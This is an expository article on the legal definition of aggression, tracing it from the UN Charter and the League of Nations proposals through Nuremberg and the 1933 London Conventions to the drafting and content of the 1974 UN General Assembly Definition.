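# Legal definitions of aggression from UN Resolution 3314 to the Kampala amendments

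## What does aggression mean in international law?

In international law, aggression is the wrongful use of armed force by one state against another. States have accused each other of it for centuries. Suppressing "acts of aggression" has been a stated purpose of the United Nations since 1945, but its founding treaty, the UN Charter, does not define the word. In *Aggression*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, Dinstein (2012) describes the old core of the idea as conduct by which a state starts a war or may drive its victim to war. States never settled whether such conduct must involve force, or whether a threat or a non-military act, such as diverting an international river, could be enough.

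Several delegations asked for a definition of aggression at the San Francisco conference of 1945, where states drafted the UN Charter. According to Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression*, a note for the UN's legal library, most members of the responsible committee thought a definition went beyond the Charter's scope and that modern techniques of warfare made it very difficult to cover every case. The Charter therefore does not define aggression, and lawyers piece the meaning together from three of its articles and from what states and courts have built on them since.

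### Three articles, four categories

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter sets out the general prohibition, under which members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

Article 51 is the main exception. A state keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and the defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

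Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. It then recommends or decides how to respond, which can include sanctions (Article 41) and military action (Article 42). The Council has fifteen member states, five of which are permanent members with a veto.

Each article thus uses a different expression for a different purpose. "Use of force" describes what a state may not do, "armed attack" sets the point at which the victim may fight back without anyone's permission, and "act of aggression" is one of the situations in which the Council may step in. The relationship between these expressions is not entirely clear. The French text of the Charter, which is as authentic as the English, adds to the confusion by using *agression armée* (armed aggression) in Article 51 where the English has "armed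 attack". The Council has little reason to clarify the terms. As Dinstein points out, its powers are the same whether it finds a threat, a breach or an aggression, so it can do everything the Charter allows without ever calling an act aggression.

Later law has added a category for individuals, which makes four in all.

**Use of force** is the broadest term. A patrol that crosses a border, wrecks an unmanned customs post and leaves has used force, even though it hurt nobody.

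An **armed attack** is a use of force grave enough to permit self-defence. The Japanese bombing of the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941 predates the UN Charter but would count as an armed attack on any reading of Article 51.

The UN Security Council can determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a state has committed an **act of aggression**. The UN General Assembly described such acts in 1974, in the Definition of Aggression annexed to its Resolution 3314 (the 1974 Definition). A state can commit one without using its own troops, for example by letting a second state use its territory to attack a third.

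An individual leader commits the **crime of aggression** by planning, preparing, initiating or executing a sufficiently grave act of aggression. A defence minister who plans an invasion may be guilty of it, but a conscript who fights in the invasion is not.

A full-scale invasion is a use of force, an armed attack and an act of aggression. A less serious incident may fit only some of these categories. In Dinstein's view, a few stray bullets that cross a border and do no harm are not an act of aggression, and a state cannot use them as a pretext for war. How serious an incident must be to count as aggression is disputed.

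### The responsibility of a state and the guilt of a leader

The crime of aggression involves a more serious act of aggression, and its defendant is a person rather than a state. A state that commits aggression breaches its obligations to another state and must stop and make good the damage, but nobody goes to prison for that breach. To convict a person, a court must also find that they took part in deciding on the aggression or carrying it out, held a sufficiently senior position, and had a guilty state of mind.

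A state can be responsible for an act of aggression for which no court could convict anyone. Under the 1974 Definition, aggression "gives rise to international responsibility", but only a *war* of aggression is a crime against international peace. Dinstein takes this to mean that an act of aggression short of war makes the state liable but exposes no individual to punishment.

An American tribunal considered how high a position a person must hold to be responsible for aggression in the High Command Case, one of the trials that followed the main one at Nuremberg. It asked whether the accused had actual power "to shape or influence" the country's policy, and declined to fix a cutoff between private soldier and commander-in-chief. The group with such power can be fairly large even in a dictatorship since, as the tribunal observed, Hitler could not have prepared and waged a war alone.

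The idea that leaders could be criminally liable for starting a war was controversial when the Allies took it up. In the summer of 1945, American, British, French and Soviet delegates met in London to draw up the charter of a tribunal for the leaders of Nazi Germany. Clark, in *Nuremberg and the Crime Against Peace*, quotes an objection from the French delegate, Professor Gros. Gros acknowledged that people often called a war of aggression an international crime, but said the only consequence was that the aggressor had to repair the damage: "there is no criminal sanction." He feared that later critics would accuse the Allies of punishing something that had not been criminal.

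### How Nuremberg tried "crimes against peace"

Article 6 of the Allies' charter for the Nuremberg tribunal, quoted in the *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, made individuals responsible for crimes against peace. These crimes included the "planning, preparation, initiation or waging of a war of aggression", or of a war that broke international treaties, as well as joining in a common plan for such a war. The article did not define a war of aggression.

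The negotiators left out a definition of aggression deliberately. Robert Jackson, who represented the United States in London and then led its prosecution team, had tried several times to include one. His last draft identified the aggressor as the state that was *first* to declare war on another, to invade it, or to attack its territory, ships or aircraft. It allowed no political, military or economic excuse, and no justification except self-defence or help to a victim of aggression. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty with the same wording in 1933, and Clark finds it surprising that its delegation did not accept the definition. The Soviet delegates wanted a narrower offence, confined to aggression by the European Axis powers in breach of treaties. Jackson wanted the law to apply to everyone and only the tribunal's jurisdiction to be limited to the Axis. The final text made the offence general,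 as Jackson wanted, but did not define aggression.

In *Opening Address for the United States*, Jackson (1946) told the judges that it was "perhaps a weakness in this Charter" that it did not define a war of aggression. Jackson then proposed the test that had been rejected in London, restoring support for armed bands, which the last London draft had left out. Jackson argued that every war in the indictment was plainly aggressive by this test, so the tribunal could leave the causes of the war to historians. Germany might well have had grievances, Jackson acknowledged, but an aggrieved country could pursue them only by peaceful means such as persuasion, propaganda, economic competition and diplomacy.

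The judges did not adopt this test or any other. Cassese's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* notes that neither the tribunal's charter nor its judgment defines aggression. The judgment instead gives a long account of events. Extracts in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* show that the tribunal relied above all on captured records of four secret meetings between 1937 and 1939 at which Hitler set out his plans to his commanders. From these it concluded that the wars were deliberate and long prepared. It found that certain defendants had planned and waged aggressive wars against ten nations (twelve in the version Cassese quotes), and it considered further discussion of the subject unnecessary.

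The tribunal also judged excuses on the facts. Defence counsel argued that Germany had attacked the Soviet Union to forestall a Soviet attack, but the tribunal found it "impossible to believe that this view was ever honestly entertained". It also rejected the argument that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall the British. The tribunal could settle these questions on the facts because the evidence was so strong. Few governments leave minutes in which the head of state explains that the only open questions are when and how to use force, and without such minutes the judges would have needed a definition much sooner.

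The judgment drew a distinction of lasting importance between acts of aggression and wars of aggression. Following the indictment, the tribunal treated the seizures of Austria and Czechoslovakia as acts of aggression, and the attack on Poland on 1 September 1939 as the first *war* of aggression. The defence stressed that German troops had met no resistance in Austria and that many people in Austria and Germany wanted a union. The tribunal thought these points immaterial because German forces had stood ready to crush any resistance, which means that a state can commit aggression without a battle.

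The most serious objection at the Nuremberg trial was that the charge of waging aggressive war was retroactive. The defence argued that before 1939 no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it, and no court existed to try it. The tribunal replied that the ban on retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it was not unjust to punish people who had attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties and must have known that this was wrong. It also relied on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy and bound 63 nations, including Germany, when the war began. The pact does not expressly make war a crime. The tribunal observed that the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war does not expressly make breaches of its rules crimes either, yet military courts had long punished soldiers for them.

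The comparison with the Hague Convention is the weaker part of this reply, because courts had tried soldiers under the laws of war for many years but had never punished anyone for starting a war. The appeal to justice is stronger, though it depends on how flagrant the case is. It fits a leader who signs a non-aggression treaty and then invades, but it would fit less well if the leader could honestly have thought the use of force lawful.

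On this basis the tribunal held that initiating a war of aggression is "the supreme international crime". It rejected the argument that only states can be held responsible for acts of state, since crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The tribunal convicted twelve defendants of crimes against peace. Eleven of them were also convicted of war crimes and, as Dinstein remarks, would arguably have received the same sentences without the convictions for crimes against peace. Only Rudolf Hess, who was sentenced to life imprisonment, was convicted of crimes against peace alone.

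### What can bind a state

Texts about aggression differ a good deal in legal force, and it helps to know which kind one is reading.

A treaty binds the states that have accepted it. If a treaty conflicts with a UN member's obligations under the UN Charter, the Charter prevails.

Customary law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. It is difficult to prove. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has held that the 1974 Definition's paragraph on armed bands reflects custom, but Wilmshurst calls the standing of the Definition as a whole "controversial".

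General Assembly resolutions on questions of peace and war are recommendations and do not bind states as Security Council decisions do. They can still help a principle become customary international law, as Cassese thinks happened after the Assembly affirmed the Nuremberg principles in 1946.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations*, known as the Friendly Relations Declaration, without a vote in 1970. The resolution spells out seven principles of the UN Charter, including the ban on force and non-intervention, the duty not to interfere by coercion in matters that another state is free to decide for itself. It is formally a recommendation, but the Assembly declared in it that the Charter principles it embodies are "basic principles of international law", and lawyers often cite it as evidence of customary international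 law.

Legal texts also differ in how much judgment they leave to whoever applies them. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because it fixes in advance what is forbidden. A duty to drive with due care is a standard, because the police officer or the court decides what counts as careful enough. Jackson's list of first acts comes close to a rule, while Article 39 is a very open standard, because it mentions an "act of aggression" without defining it.

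### What a definition might be for

Which of the two is better depends on the definition's purpose. A definition could guide the Security Council in deciding whether aggression has occurred, let states know in advance what is forbidden, or support a criminal conviction. The General Assembly had more than one of these purposes in mind in 1952, when it resolved that a definition was "possible and desirable" both for international peace and security and for the development of international criminal law.

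A single text may not be able to guide the Security Council, warn states and define a crime. The guide can be loose because the Council is free to depart from it, and some states feared that a tighter one would deprive the UN of flexibility. A warning to states has to be clear enough for a government's lawyers to apply before troops move. A criminal definition has to be clearer still to meet the objection that the defence raised at Nuremberg, and it must cover what the accused did and knew as well as what the state did.

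In 1994, the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, was drafting a statute for an international criminal court. In a comment quoted by Wilmshurst, it said that the 1974 Definition deals with aggression by states and was intended as a guide for the Security Council, "not as a definition for judicial use". The Commission still thought that a court could get some guidance from it.

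## Why did the League of Nations and the 1933 treaties fail to settle who the aggressor is?

The League of Nations faced the choice between a rule and a standard about twenty years before the UN did. In Article 10 of its founding treaty, the Covenant (League of Nations, 1919), members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" each other's territory and independence. The Covenant did not define aggression and left the response to the League's Council, a small body of great powers and elected members that normally had to decide unanimously. Between 1923 and 1933, governments tried to help the Council name an aggressor, first with a list of factors to weigh, then with a presumption, and finally with a list of forbidden acts.

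### Factors for the Council to weigh

The League's draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 promised states that if they reduced their armies, the others would come to their aid if they were attacked. Article 4 of the League of Nations' *Text of the Treaty of Mutual Assistance* gave the Council four days from notice of the fighting to decide which side was the victim. The draft called aggressive war an international crime but did not define the term.

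In the League of Nations' *Commentary on the Definition of a Case of Aggression*, a special committee under Lord Robert Cecil relied on the League's military advisers, who thought it "impossible to decide even in theory what constitutes an act of aggression". They believed the two traditional tests, mobilisation and the crossing of a frontier, no longer worked. Mobilisation had once meant calling up the reserves, but it now began much earlier, with stocks of raw materials and plans for industry that a government could pass off as ordinary prudence. By the time the army itself mobilised, it was too late to act. Crossing a frontier was also an unreliable sign, since a small state might have to cross first to take up a good defensive position before a stronger neighbour massed its forces. Where two armies already faced each other across a border, it could be very hard to prove which had crossed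 first.

The committee therefore wanted to leave the Council "complete discretion". It suggested six factors:

- industrial and economic mobilisation
- secret military mobilisation, including the use of irregular troops
- attack by air, by sea or with chemical weapons
- the presence of one side's forces on the other's territory
- refusal to withdraw behind a line set by the Council
- an aggressive policy, together with refusal to submit the dispute to the Council or the League's court

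The committee thought some attacks would still be conclusive, such as a large-scale attack on another state's territory or a surprise attack with poison gas from the air.

This was sensible enough as advice to the Council, but governments were supposed to rely on it when they disarmed. Their objections appear in *General Scheme of the Provisions of the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance*, the League's digest of their replies. Many doubted that the Council could agree in four days, or within any time limit. Some feared that the unanimity rule would stop it from acting, or that the attacker would use the delay to destroy its victim. Others did not want the Council deciding where their troops went. Eighteen governments approved the draft in principle, but in 1924 the League replaced it with another scheme.

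### A presumption in place of proof

The new scheme, the Geneva Protocol, required its signatories to take their disputes to a court, to arbitrators or to the Council. Nicolas Politis of Greece and Edvard Benes of Czechoslovakia presented it to the League's Assembly. In *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (1924), they considered aggression fairly easy to define, because the aggressor was any state that resorted to force in breach of its obligations under the Covenant or the Protocol. The difficulty, in their view, was establishing who had started the fighting once both sides were firing.

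They did not think a vote of the Council could settle this. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single member could deprive the victim of help. If a majority was enough, states might have to join in sanctions against a country they believed innocent. The Protocol's answer was a presumption, which would have worked as follows once fighting broke out:

1. The Council looks at how each side behaved in the dispute. A state is presumed to be the aggressor if it refused peaceful settlement, rejected the resulting decision, or broke provisional measures ordered by the Council. The same applies if it went to war over something already ruled to be the other side's domestic affair, without first taking the matter to the Council or the Assembly.
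2. The presumption stands unless the Council unanimously decides otherwise. The votes of the parties do not count.
3. If no presumption arises, the Council must itself name the aggressor, and must do so unanimously.
4. If it cannot agree, it must order an armistice, on terms that it may fix by a two-thirds majority. A state that rejects or breaks the armistice is the aggressor.
5. The Council then calls on the signatories to apply sanctions, without a further vote.

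Suppose two signatories quarrel over fishing rights, and one asks for arbitration while the other refuses and attacks. Under the Covenant alone, a Council member friendly to the attacker could have blocked any finding. Under the Protocol, that member could not block it, because the attacker would be presumed the aggressor until every disinterested member agreed to lift the presumption.

The scheme identified the aggressor by who had refused arbitration, which is usually on the diplomatic record, rather than by who had started the war, which is hard to establish. But a state that refused arbitration and was then attacked could still have been presumed the aggressor. Arbitration was also unavailable for disputes that aimed to revise treaties or change a signatory's territory, so a government that resented the borders drawn after the First World War had little to gain from it. Britain's new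 Conservative government rejected the Protocol in 1925, and it never came into force.

### Five acts and no excuses

Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a different method to the Disarmament Conference in Geneva on 6 February 1933. The Soviet Union did not yet belong to the League and did not trust it. In his speech, printed in the League of Nations' *Thirty-First Meeting* (1933), Litvinov pointed out that any international body would consist entirely of capitalist governments, many of which had no normal relations with Moscow. He asked the other delegates to imagine their own country as the only capitalist one, with Soviet governments as its judges. If there had to be judges, Litvinov wanted them to have precise instructions, which the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had not provided when it renounced war.

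Litvinov's draft listed five acts and defined the aggressor as the first state to commit any of them. It also listed excuses that could never justify such an act, including the victim's backwardness or misgovernment, danger to foreign residents, revolution, unpaid debts, broken treaties, boycotts and frontier incidents. A state that saw foreign troops gathering near its border could make its own military preparations, but could not cross the frontier. Litvinov attached "infinitely greater importance" to the list of excuses than to the list of acts. He argued that in most wars nobody seriously doubted who had attacked first, and the controversy was about whether the attack was justified.

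A committee of seventeen states revised the draft under the chairmanship of Politis. According to Politis (1933), in *Report of the Committee on Security Questions*, the aggressor is the state that is first to do any of the following:

- declare war on another state
- invade another state's territory with its armed forces, with or without a declaration of war
- attack another state's territory, vessels or aircraft with its land, naval or air forces
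- blockade another state's coasts or ports
- support armed bands formed on its territory that have invaded another state, or refuse that state's request to do everything in its power to deprive them of help

Whether a state is the aggressor depends on the order of events, so a state whose neighbour invades it may declare war or invade in turn without becoming an aggressor. The committee used "territory" to mean land over which a state actually exercises authority, so a state could not excuse invading a disputed province under another state's control by claiming the province as its own.

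The clause on armed bands was new and looser than the rest of the list. A raid from a state's territory made that state an aggressor only if it was complicit, either by supporting the band or by failing to take the measures it could. A government that had done what it could along a remote and thinly populated frontier was not responsible. Politis accepted that someone would have to decide in each case what measures a state could have taken.

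The committee kept the ban on excuses general, stating that no political, military, economic or other consideration could justify any of the five acts, and moved the examples to an annex. Politis applied the same reasoning to provocation. The victim could reply in kind if the provocation was itself one of the five acts, but a lesser provocation did not excuse any of them. A state with a genuine grievance could use peaceful procedures or break off diplomatic and economic relations. The Norwegian delegate, Lange, had worried that listing things that do not justify war might make them look acceptable. To address this, the annex stated that it did not legitimize any breach of international law.

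All of this assumes that people can find out who acted first, so the committee also adopted a Belgian plan for establishing the facts. Any government could ask for a standing commission of five foreign diplomats or military attachés already posted in its capital, chosen by that government from an approved list of ten. If it believed itself attacked or threatened, it could send the commission to investigate at once, and the accused state could do the same with its own commission. The commissions would report what they found and give no legal opinion. They could act quickly but would be weak, because each government would decide what its commission could examine.

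### The case for an elastic definition

Politis recorded that six committee members (Britain, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain and Switzerland) preferred an "elastic" definition. They wanted an international body to weigh all the circumstances and thought it essential that the parties agree to submit the facts to its judgment.

Delegates had already argued the point in the conference's Political Commission, as its minutes of 10 March 1933 show. The Soviet delegate, Dovgalevsky, said that his government had tried to make the definition as rigid as possible to leave little room for subjective judgment. Anthony Eden replied for Britain that nobody could foresee how rigid tests would work in particular circumstances, and that they might brand the victim as the aggressor. The Chinese delegate, Lo, had just recalled an old warning that a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post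 for the guilty". Gibson, for the United States, added that some ways of using force would always fall outside a definition, and that some of the acts in the Soviet draft need not be aggression.

The objection that an aggressor cannot be identified so mechanically has force. Japan raised it while occupying Manchuria, but so did Switzerland and Spain, which had no obvious plans of conquest. In 1923 the military advisers had described a small state that moves first because it cannot survive a first blow. That state is an aggressor under the 1933 list, though the Soviet draft would have let it mobilise and wait.

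Litvinov's reply is also strong, because an elastic definition works only as well as the body that applies it. A government that expects hostile judges has good reason to prefer a text that leaves them little to decide. The two camps disagreed about whom they could trust as well as about aggression, and better drafting could settle only their disagreement about aggression.

The committee itself became more cautious when a finding of aggression could oblige other states to help the victim, as it could under the European security pact the committee also drafted. Politis (1933), *Draft Report on the work of the Committee on Security Questions*, repeats the same list but omits the naval blockade, because the members did not think every blockade should create a duty to assist.

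### The London Conventions and the attack on Finland

The Disarmament Conference never adopted the definition, so the Soviet Union put it into treaties with willing states. On 3 July 1933, in London, it signed the *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (League of Nations, 1933) with Afghanistan, Estonia, Latvia, Persia, Poland, Romania and Turkey. It signed a second convention the next day with Czechoslovakia, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, and a third with Lithuania on 5 July. Finland joined the first in January 1934. The Soviet Union was the only great power to take part; Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States stayed out. The conventions contained the five acts and the forbidden excuses, but no fact-finding commissions or sanctions. Jackson later offered their wording to the judges at Nuremberg.

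The Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 tested the 1933 definition. That autumn Moscow asked Finland for territory to protect Leningrad, and the talks broke down in November. On 26 November the Soviet government accused Finnish troops of shelling its soldiers at the border village of Mainila and demanded that Finland pull its troops back 20 to 25 kilometres. Historians generally believe the Soviet side staged the incident. Finland offered to discuss a mutual withdrawal and proposed a joint inquiry by the two countries' frontier commissioners under a 1928 agreement. Moscow did not respond to the proposed inquiry and renounced its non-aggression treaty with Finland. On 30 November Soviet troops crossed the border and Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki and Viipuri.

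Moscow cited the security of Leningrad and "fresh armed provocations" by the Finnish military as justification, but also denied that there was a war. On 2 December it announced its recognition of a "Popular Government" of Finland, led by the communist Otto Kuusinen and based in Terijoki, a village just inside the border. It signed a treaty of friendship with that government the same day. Vyacheslav Molotov, who had replaced Litvinov as foreign minister, told the League that the Soviet Union was at peace with Finland, that the new government had asked for its military help, and that the Finns appealing to Geneva did not represent their people.

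The League reached a verdict eleven days after Finland's appeal. In its report of 14 December, the Assembly of the League of Nations (1939) quoted the Convention's articles on invasion and attack. It answered the Leningrad argument by citing the ban on military and political excuses, and the claim of provocation by citing the annex, which rules out frontier incidents as a justification. It found that Kuusinen's government was not the government of Finland in law or in fact, since the real one had the confidence of a parliament elected that July. As supporting evidence, the Assembly used the idea behind the Geneva Protocol and compared how the two sides had behaved before and after the attack. Finland had not refused any peaceful procedure, while the Soviet Union had ignored or rejected several.

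The Assembly condemned the Soviet Union and urged every member to give Finland whatever material and humanitarian help it could. The Council expelled the Soviet Union from the League. Neither body ordered sanctions, and members were wary even of the appeal for help. *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* (Cremins, 1939), an account by Ireland's delegate, records that Switzerland, China, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states abstained in the Assembly. The Scandinavian states abstained on the parts of the resolution that touched on sanctions, and Belgium and the Netherlands declared that the League's technical help for Finland did not imply collective action. The Baltic states were parties to the London Conventions. The United States, which had never joined the League, lent Finland $10 million, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Northern Europe*. Finland fought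 largely alone and gave up territory to the Soviet Union in March 1940.

The press report *Most Likely to Be Expelled* quotes the Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, as saying of the help promised to Finland that "China got nothing like that". His colleague Lo had similarly complained in 1933 that the man in the street would wonder why delegates were looking for a definition while a known aggression went on.

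The failure in Finland was one of enforcement rather than wording. Moscow was the aggressor under the Convention's definition, and the text ruled out most of its excuses in advance, but nobody was obliged to act on the result. Politis had said openly in his report that defining the aggressor and punishing it were separate questions, and that a strict definition did not lead automatically to sanctions.

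But Finland was an easy case, because even a flexible definition would have covered a full-scale invasion with air raids on the capital. The Assembly also found that the Soviet Union had breached the Covenant and the Kellogg-Briand Pact. A less clear-cut case would have exposed two weaknesses in the 1933 wording.

One gap in the Convention concerns consent to foreign troops. Litvinov's draft had covered troops who enter a country "without the permission of the Government", but the committee dropped that clause, and the Convention gives no test for deciding which of two rival governments represents a state. The Assembly had to rely on elections and recognition instead. That was simple when the rival government sat in a border village under Soviet protection, but it would have been much harder in a real civil war.

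The other difficulty concerns the shelling at Mainila. Under the annex, a frontier incident cannot excuse an attack unless it amounts to one of the five acts, and Politis had explained that artillery fire across a border counts as an attack even if no soldier crosses it. The text sets no minimum level of gravity. Read literally, it would have made Finland the aggressor if Finnish guns really had fired first, and would have let the Soviet Union invade in reply. A rule based on who acted first gives an attacker a reason to fake an attack by the other side. The Assembly avoided the difficulty by referring to "frontier incidents or alleged frontier incidents". A commission of foreign diplomats in Helsinki could have inspected the Finnish gun positions within days. But in 1933 the Soviet delegation had declined to give its views on such commissions until the definition was settled, and the London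 Conventions did not provide for them.

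## How was the 1974 UN definition negotiated, and what does it say?

The founders of the United Nations declined at San Francisco to repeat the 1933 attempt to define aggression, partly because the Security Council can act without finding that aggression has occurred. Some states still saw no need for a definition in the 1960s and, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of Special Committee* (1969), feared that one might encourage aggressors.

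The Soviet Union reopened the question in November 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, with a proposal much like its 1933 definition. The General Assembly referred it to the International Law Commission. Wilmshurst recounts that the Commission debated in 1951 whether to list aggressive acts or describe aggression in general terms, chose a general description, and then could not agree on one. Its rapporteur, Jean Spiropoulos, believed that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The Commission nevertheless included acts of aggression, still undefined, among the offences in its draft criminal code.

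The Assembly then tried special committees of member states. One met in 1953 and decided unanimously not to vote on any of the texts before it. Another met in 1956 and reported its members' disagreements. The Assembly asked only that a third committee say when it should return to the question, and that committee put the matter off in 1959, 1962 and 1965.

In September 1967 the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to treat the definition as urgent, and that December the Assembly set up a fourth committee of 35 member states. It met every year until 1974.

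### The Soviet, thirteen-Power and six-Power drafts

By 1969 the fourth committee had three drafts. The Soviet Union wrote one, and thirteen smaller and middle-sized states, including Mexico, Ghana, Iran, Cyprus and Yugoslavia, sponsored another. The third came from Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These six had been reluctant to define aggression at all. In *A Proposed Definition of Aggression*, Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor who followed the committee's work, quotes Britain's Lord Caradon as calling a definition "undesirable, unacceptable and unnecessary".

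| | Soviet draft | Thirteen-Power draft | Six-Power draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used force first | Part of the definition | Part of the test for each listed act | Not mentioned |
| Purpose of the force | Matters only for subversion | Not mentioned | Central: for example, to take territory, change a government or obtain concessions |
| Armed bands | Sending them is "indirect aggression" | The victim may protect itself at home, but may not use force in self-defence against the state behind them | Organising, supporting or directing them can be aggression |
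| Lawful force | Any force the UN Charter permits, including force by dependent peoples seeking self-determination | Proportionate self-defence against an armed attack, and action under the Security Council's authority | Self-defence, and force authorised by UN bodies or regional organisations consistently with the Charter |

The UN General Assembly's *Report of Special Committee* for 1970 records the arguments. Supporters of a first-use test argued that it rested on a fact others could check and put the burden of proof on whoever had struck first. They said a test of intent would require the victim to prove what the attacker had been thinking. It would also encourage every attacker to plead a harmless purpose, which would bring back the old idea of the just war. They also saw a gap in the six-Power draft, which listed forbidden purposes and forbidden means. A state that invaded its neighbour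 to enforce an arbitration award might fall outside the definition, because that purpose was not on the list.

The six Powers replied with cases in which a first-use test gives the wrong answer or none. A state might answer a very small attack with a huge one, or two states might attack each other at the same time. They also pointed out that the UN Charter distinguishes aggression from other breaches of the peace, and said that years of study had produced no way of distinguishing the two except by intent. They answered the just-war objection by separating intent from motive. A state that intends to end its neighbour's independence is an aggressor even if its motive is to free the people there from an oppressive government. This distinction deals well with excuses, but somebody must still prove what a government intended.

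The six Powers wanted the definition to cover indirect force. They said that armed bands and sponsored terrorism were the main methods of aggression of the day, and that leaving them out would seem to permit them. Their opponents replied that the Charter lets a state fight back without the Security Council's permission because an open attack leaves no time to consult it, whereas infiltration usually leaves time. They also feared that an expansionist government would call its domestic opponents foreign agents to justify invading a neighbouring country. In 1970 the Soviet delegation offered to postpone the question of indirect aggression.

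States disagreed just as much about when force was lawful. The thirteen Powers wanted to limit self-defence to proportionate force, and they would not let a regional organisation use force without the Security Council's authority. Some supporters of the six-Power draft thought that bodies such as the Organization of American States had a limited power to do so. The Soviet Union and the thirteen wanted the definition to protect peoples fighting colonial rule, but the six thought this did not belong in a text about states attacking other states.

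Relations between the blocs had improved by 1973, and the committee finished that year's session with a single draft. Ferencz reports in *Defining Aggression* that nobody raised proportionality any more, and that all sides now accepted that the list of acts of aggression should include some indirect force. They still disagreed about how much weight to give the first use of force, how far a state could support armed bands, and what to do about self-determination. In the spring of 1974 small negotiating teams worked on these points, sometimes at night and at weekends. The committee adopted the text by consensus on 12 April, and the General Assembly approved it without a vote on 14 December.

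### Articles 1 to 4: which acts are aggression

The UN General Assembly (1974) defined aggression in Article 1 as the use of armed force by one state against the "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence" of another, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. The wording follows Article 2(4) of the Charter, but leaves out threats and adds "armed", which excludes economic pressure. The thirteen Powers had wanted "sovereignty", and the Soviet Union agreed to it on the understanding that it added nothing to territorial integrity and political independence. Under a note to the article, the term "State" does not depend on recognition or UN membership. This gave the six Powers much of what they had sought with a clause on "political entities" whose statehood was disputed. The American delegate concluded from the article's final words, "as set out in this Definition",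 that some illegal uses of force are not aggression.

Under the first-use presumption in Article 2, a state's first use of armed force in violation of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may still conclude that a finding of aggression would not be justified in light of "other relevant circumstances". The article's one example is that the acts or their consequences were not grave enough.

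The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1974) includes closing statements in which delegates interpreted the agreed wording differently. They differed most sharply over what happens if the Security Council cannot reach a decision, for instance because of a veto. Romania held that the presumption of aggression then remains, and France agreed that only the Council could rebut it. Mexico pointed out that in the 1973 draft the presumption held "provided, however, that" the Council could decide otherwise, while the final text uses "although". According to the Mexican delegate, the old wording would have made the presumption depend on a Council decision, while the new wording keeps the principle separate from the procedure. The United States held instead that if the Council makes no finding, one must assume that the evidence did not persuade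 it.

If a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes a finding against its ally, there is no aggressor under the American reading, while under the Romanian reading the ally remains the presumed aggressor, though no one is obliged to act. Cyprus remarked that the principle roughly followed the Geneva Protocol of 1924, which had also used a presumption to get around a divided League Council.

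Delegates also disagreed about intent. The 1973 draft had expressly allowed the Council to consider "the purposes of the States involved", but the final text omits these words. Japan said it had agreed to drop them at the last minute, on the clear understanding that intent remained an essential factor. Britain, the United States and Canada also thought that the "relevant circumstances" included intent, as did the Soviet Union, once the strictest defender of first use. Mexico maintained that intentions had no legal relevance under the definition, and Syria and Yugoslavia held that they could not excuse an attack. Cyprus said that including intent would make "a mockery of the whole definition". The final text does not settle the matter. The phrase "other relevant circumstances" is broad enough to cover a government's purposes, but the negotiators removed the explicit reference to them.

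States also disagreed over the phrase "in contravention of the Charter". The Soviet Union had insisted on it because, without it, a state that used force lawfully could be called an aggressor. France objected that the phrase let the attacker judge its own case, because every attacker claims to be acting within the Charter.

Article 3 lists seven acts that qualify as aggression, with or without a declaration of war:

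- (a) invasion or attack, a military occupation that results from it, however temporary, or annexation by force
- (b) bombardment, or the use of any weapons against another state's territory
- (c) blockade of ports or coasts
- (d) an attack on another state's land, sea or air forces, or on its "marine and air fleets"
- (e) the use of troops stationed abroad by agreement in breach of its conditions, or keeping them there after it ends
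- (f) allowing another state to use one's territory for aggression against a third
- (g) sending armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries who carry out armed force as grave as the acts above, or substantial involvement in it

Much of this list comes from the 1933 one, but it drops declarations of war and adds (e) and (f). In 1970 a delegate had pointed out that none of the three drafts covered a state that lends its territory to an attacker, as (f) now does. The clause on occupation mattered particularly to the Arab states, which according to Ferencz wanted to treat any military occupation as continuing aggression. Some delegates regarded occupation as a consequence of aggression, and recalled that the Allies had occupied territory during the Second World War. The definition therefore includes only occupation that results from an invasion or attack. An agreed note to (b) confirms that "any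 weapons" covers both conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Clause (g) was among the hardest to agree on, and the negotiators settled it by narrowing earlier proposals on organising and supporting armed bands to "sending" them.

Some states would not accept two of the other clauses until the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, added notes on them. Landlocked states wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea. The text still mentions only ports and coasts, but a note adds that the definition does not justify blocking a landlocked country's routes to the sea. Wilmshurst observes that this did not satisfy everyone.

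Coastal states feared that the words "marine and air fleets" might make them aggressors for arresting foreign trawlers. Ecuador wanted the phrase deleted and defended its right to detain and penalise vessels acting unlawfully in its waters. Japan, which depends on shipping, replied that an attack on its fleet would amount to a blockade of its coast, but accepted that the clause did not cover isolated and minor incidents. The Sixth Committee kept the phrase and noted that nothing in the definition affected a state's authority to exercise its rights within its own jurisdiction, as long as it did so in keeping with the Charter.

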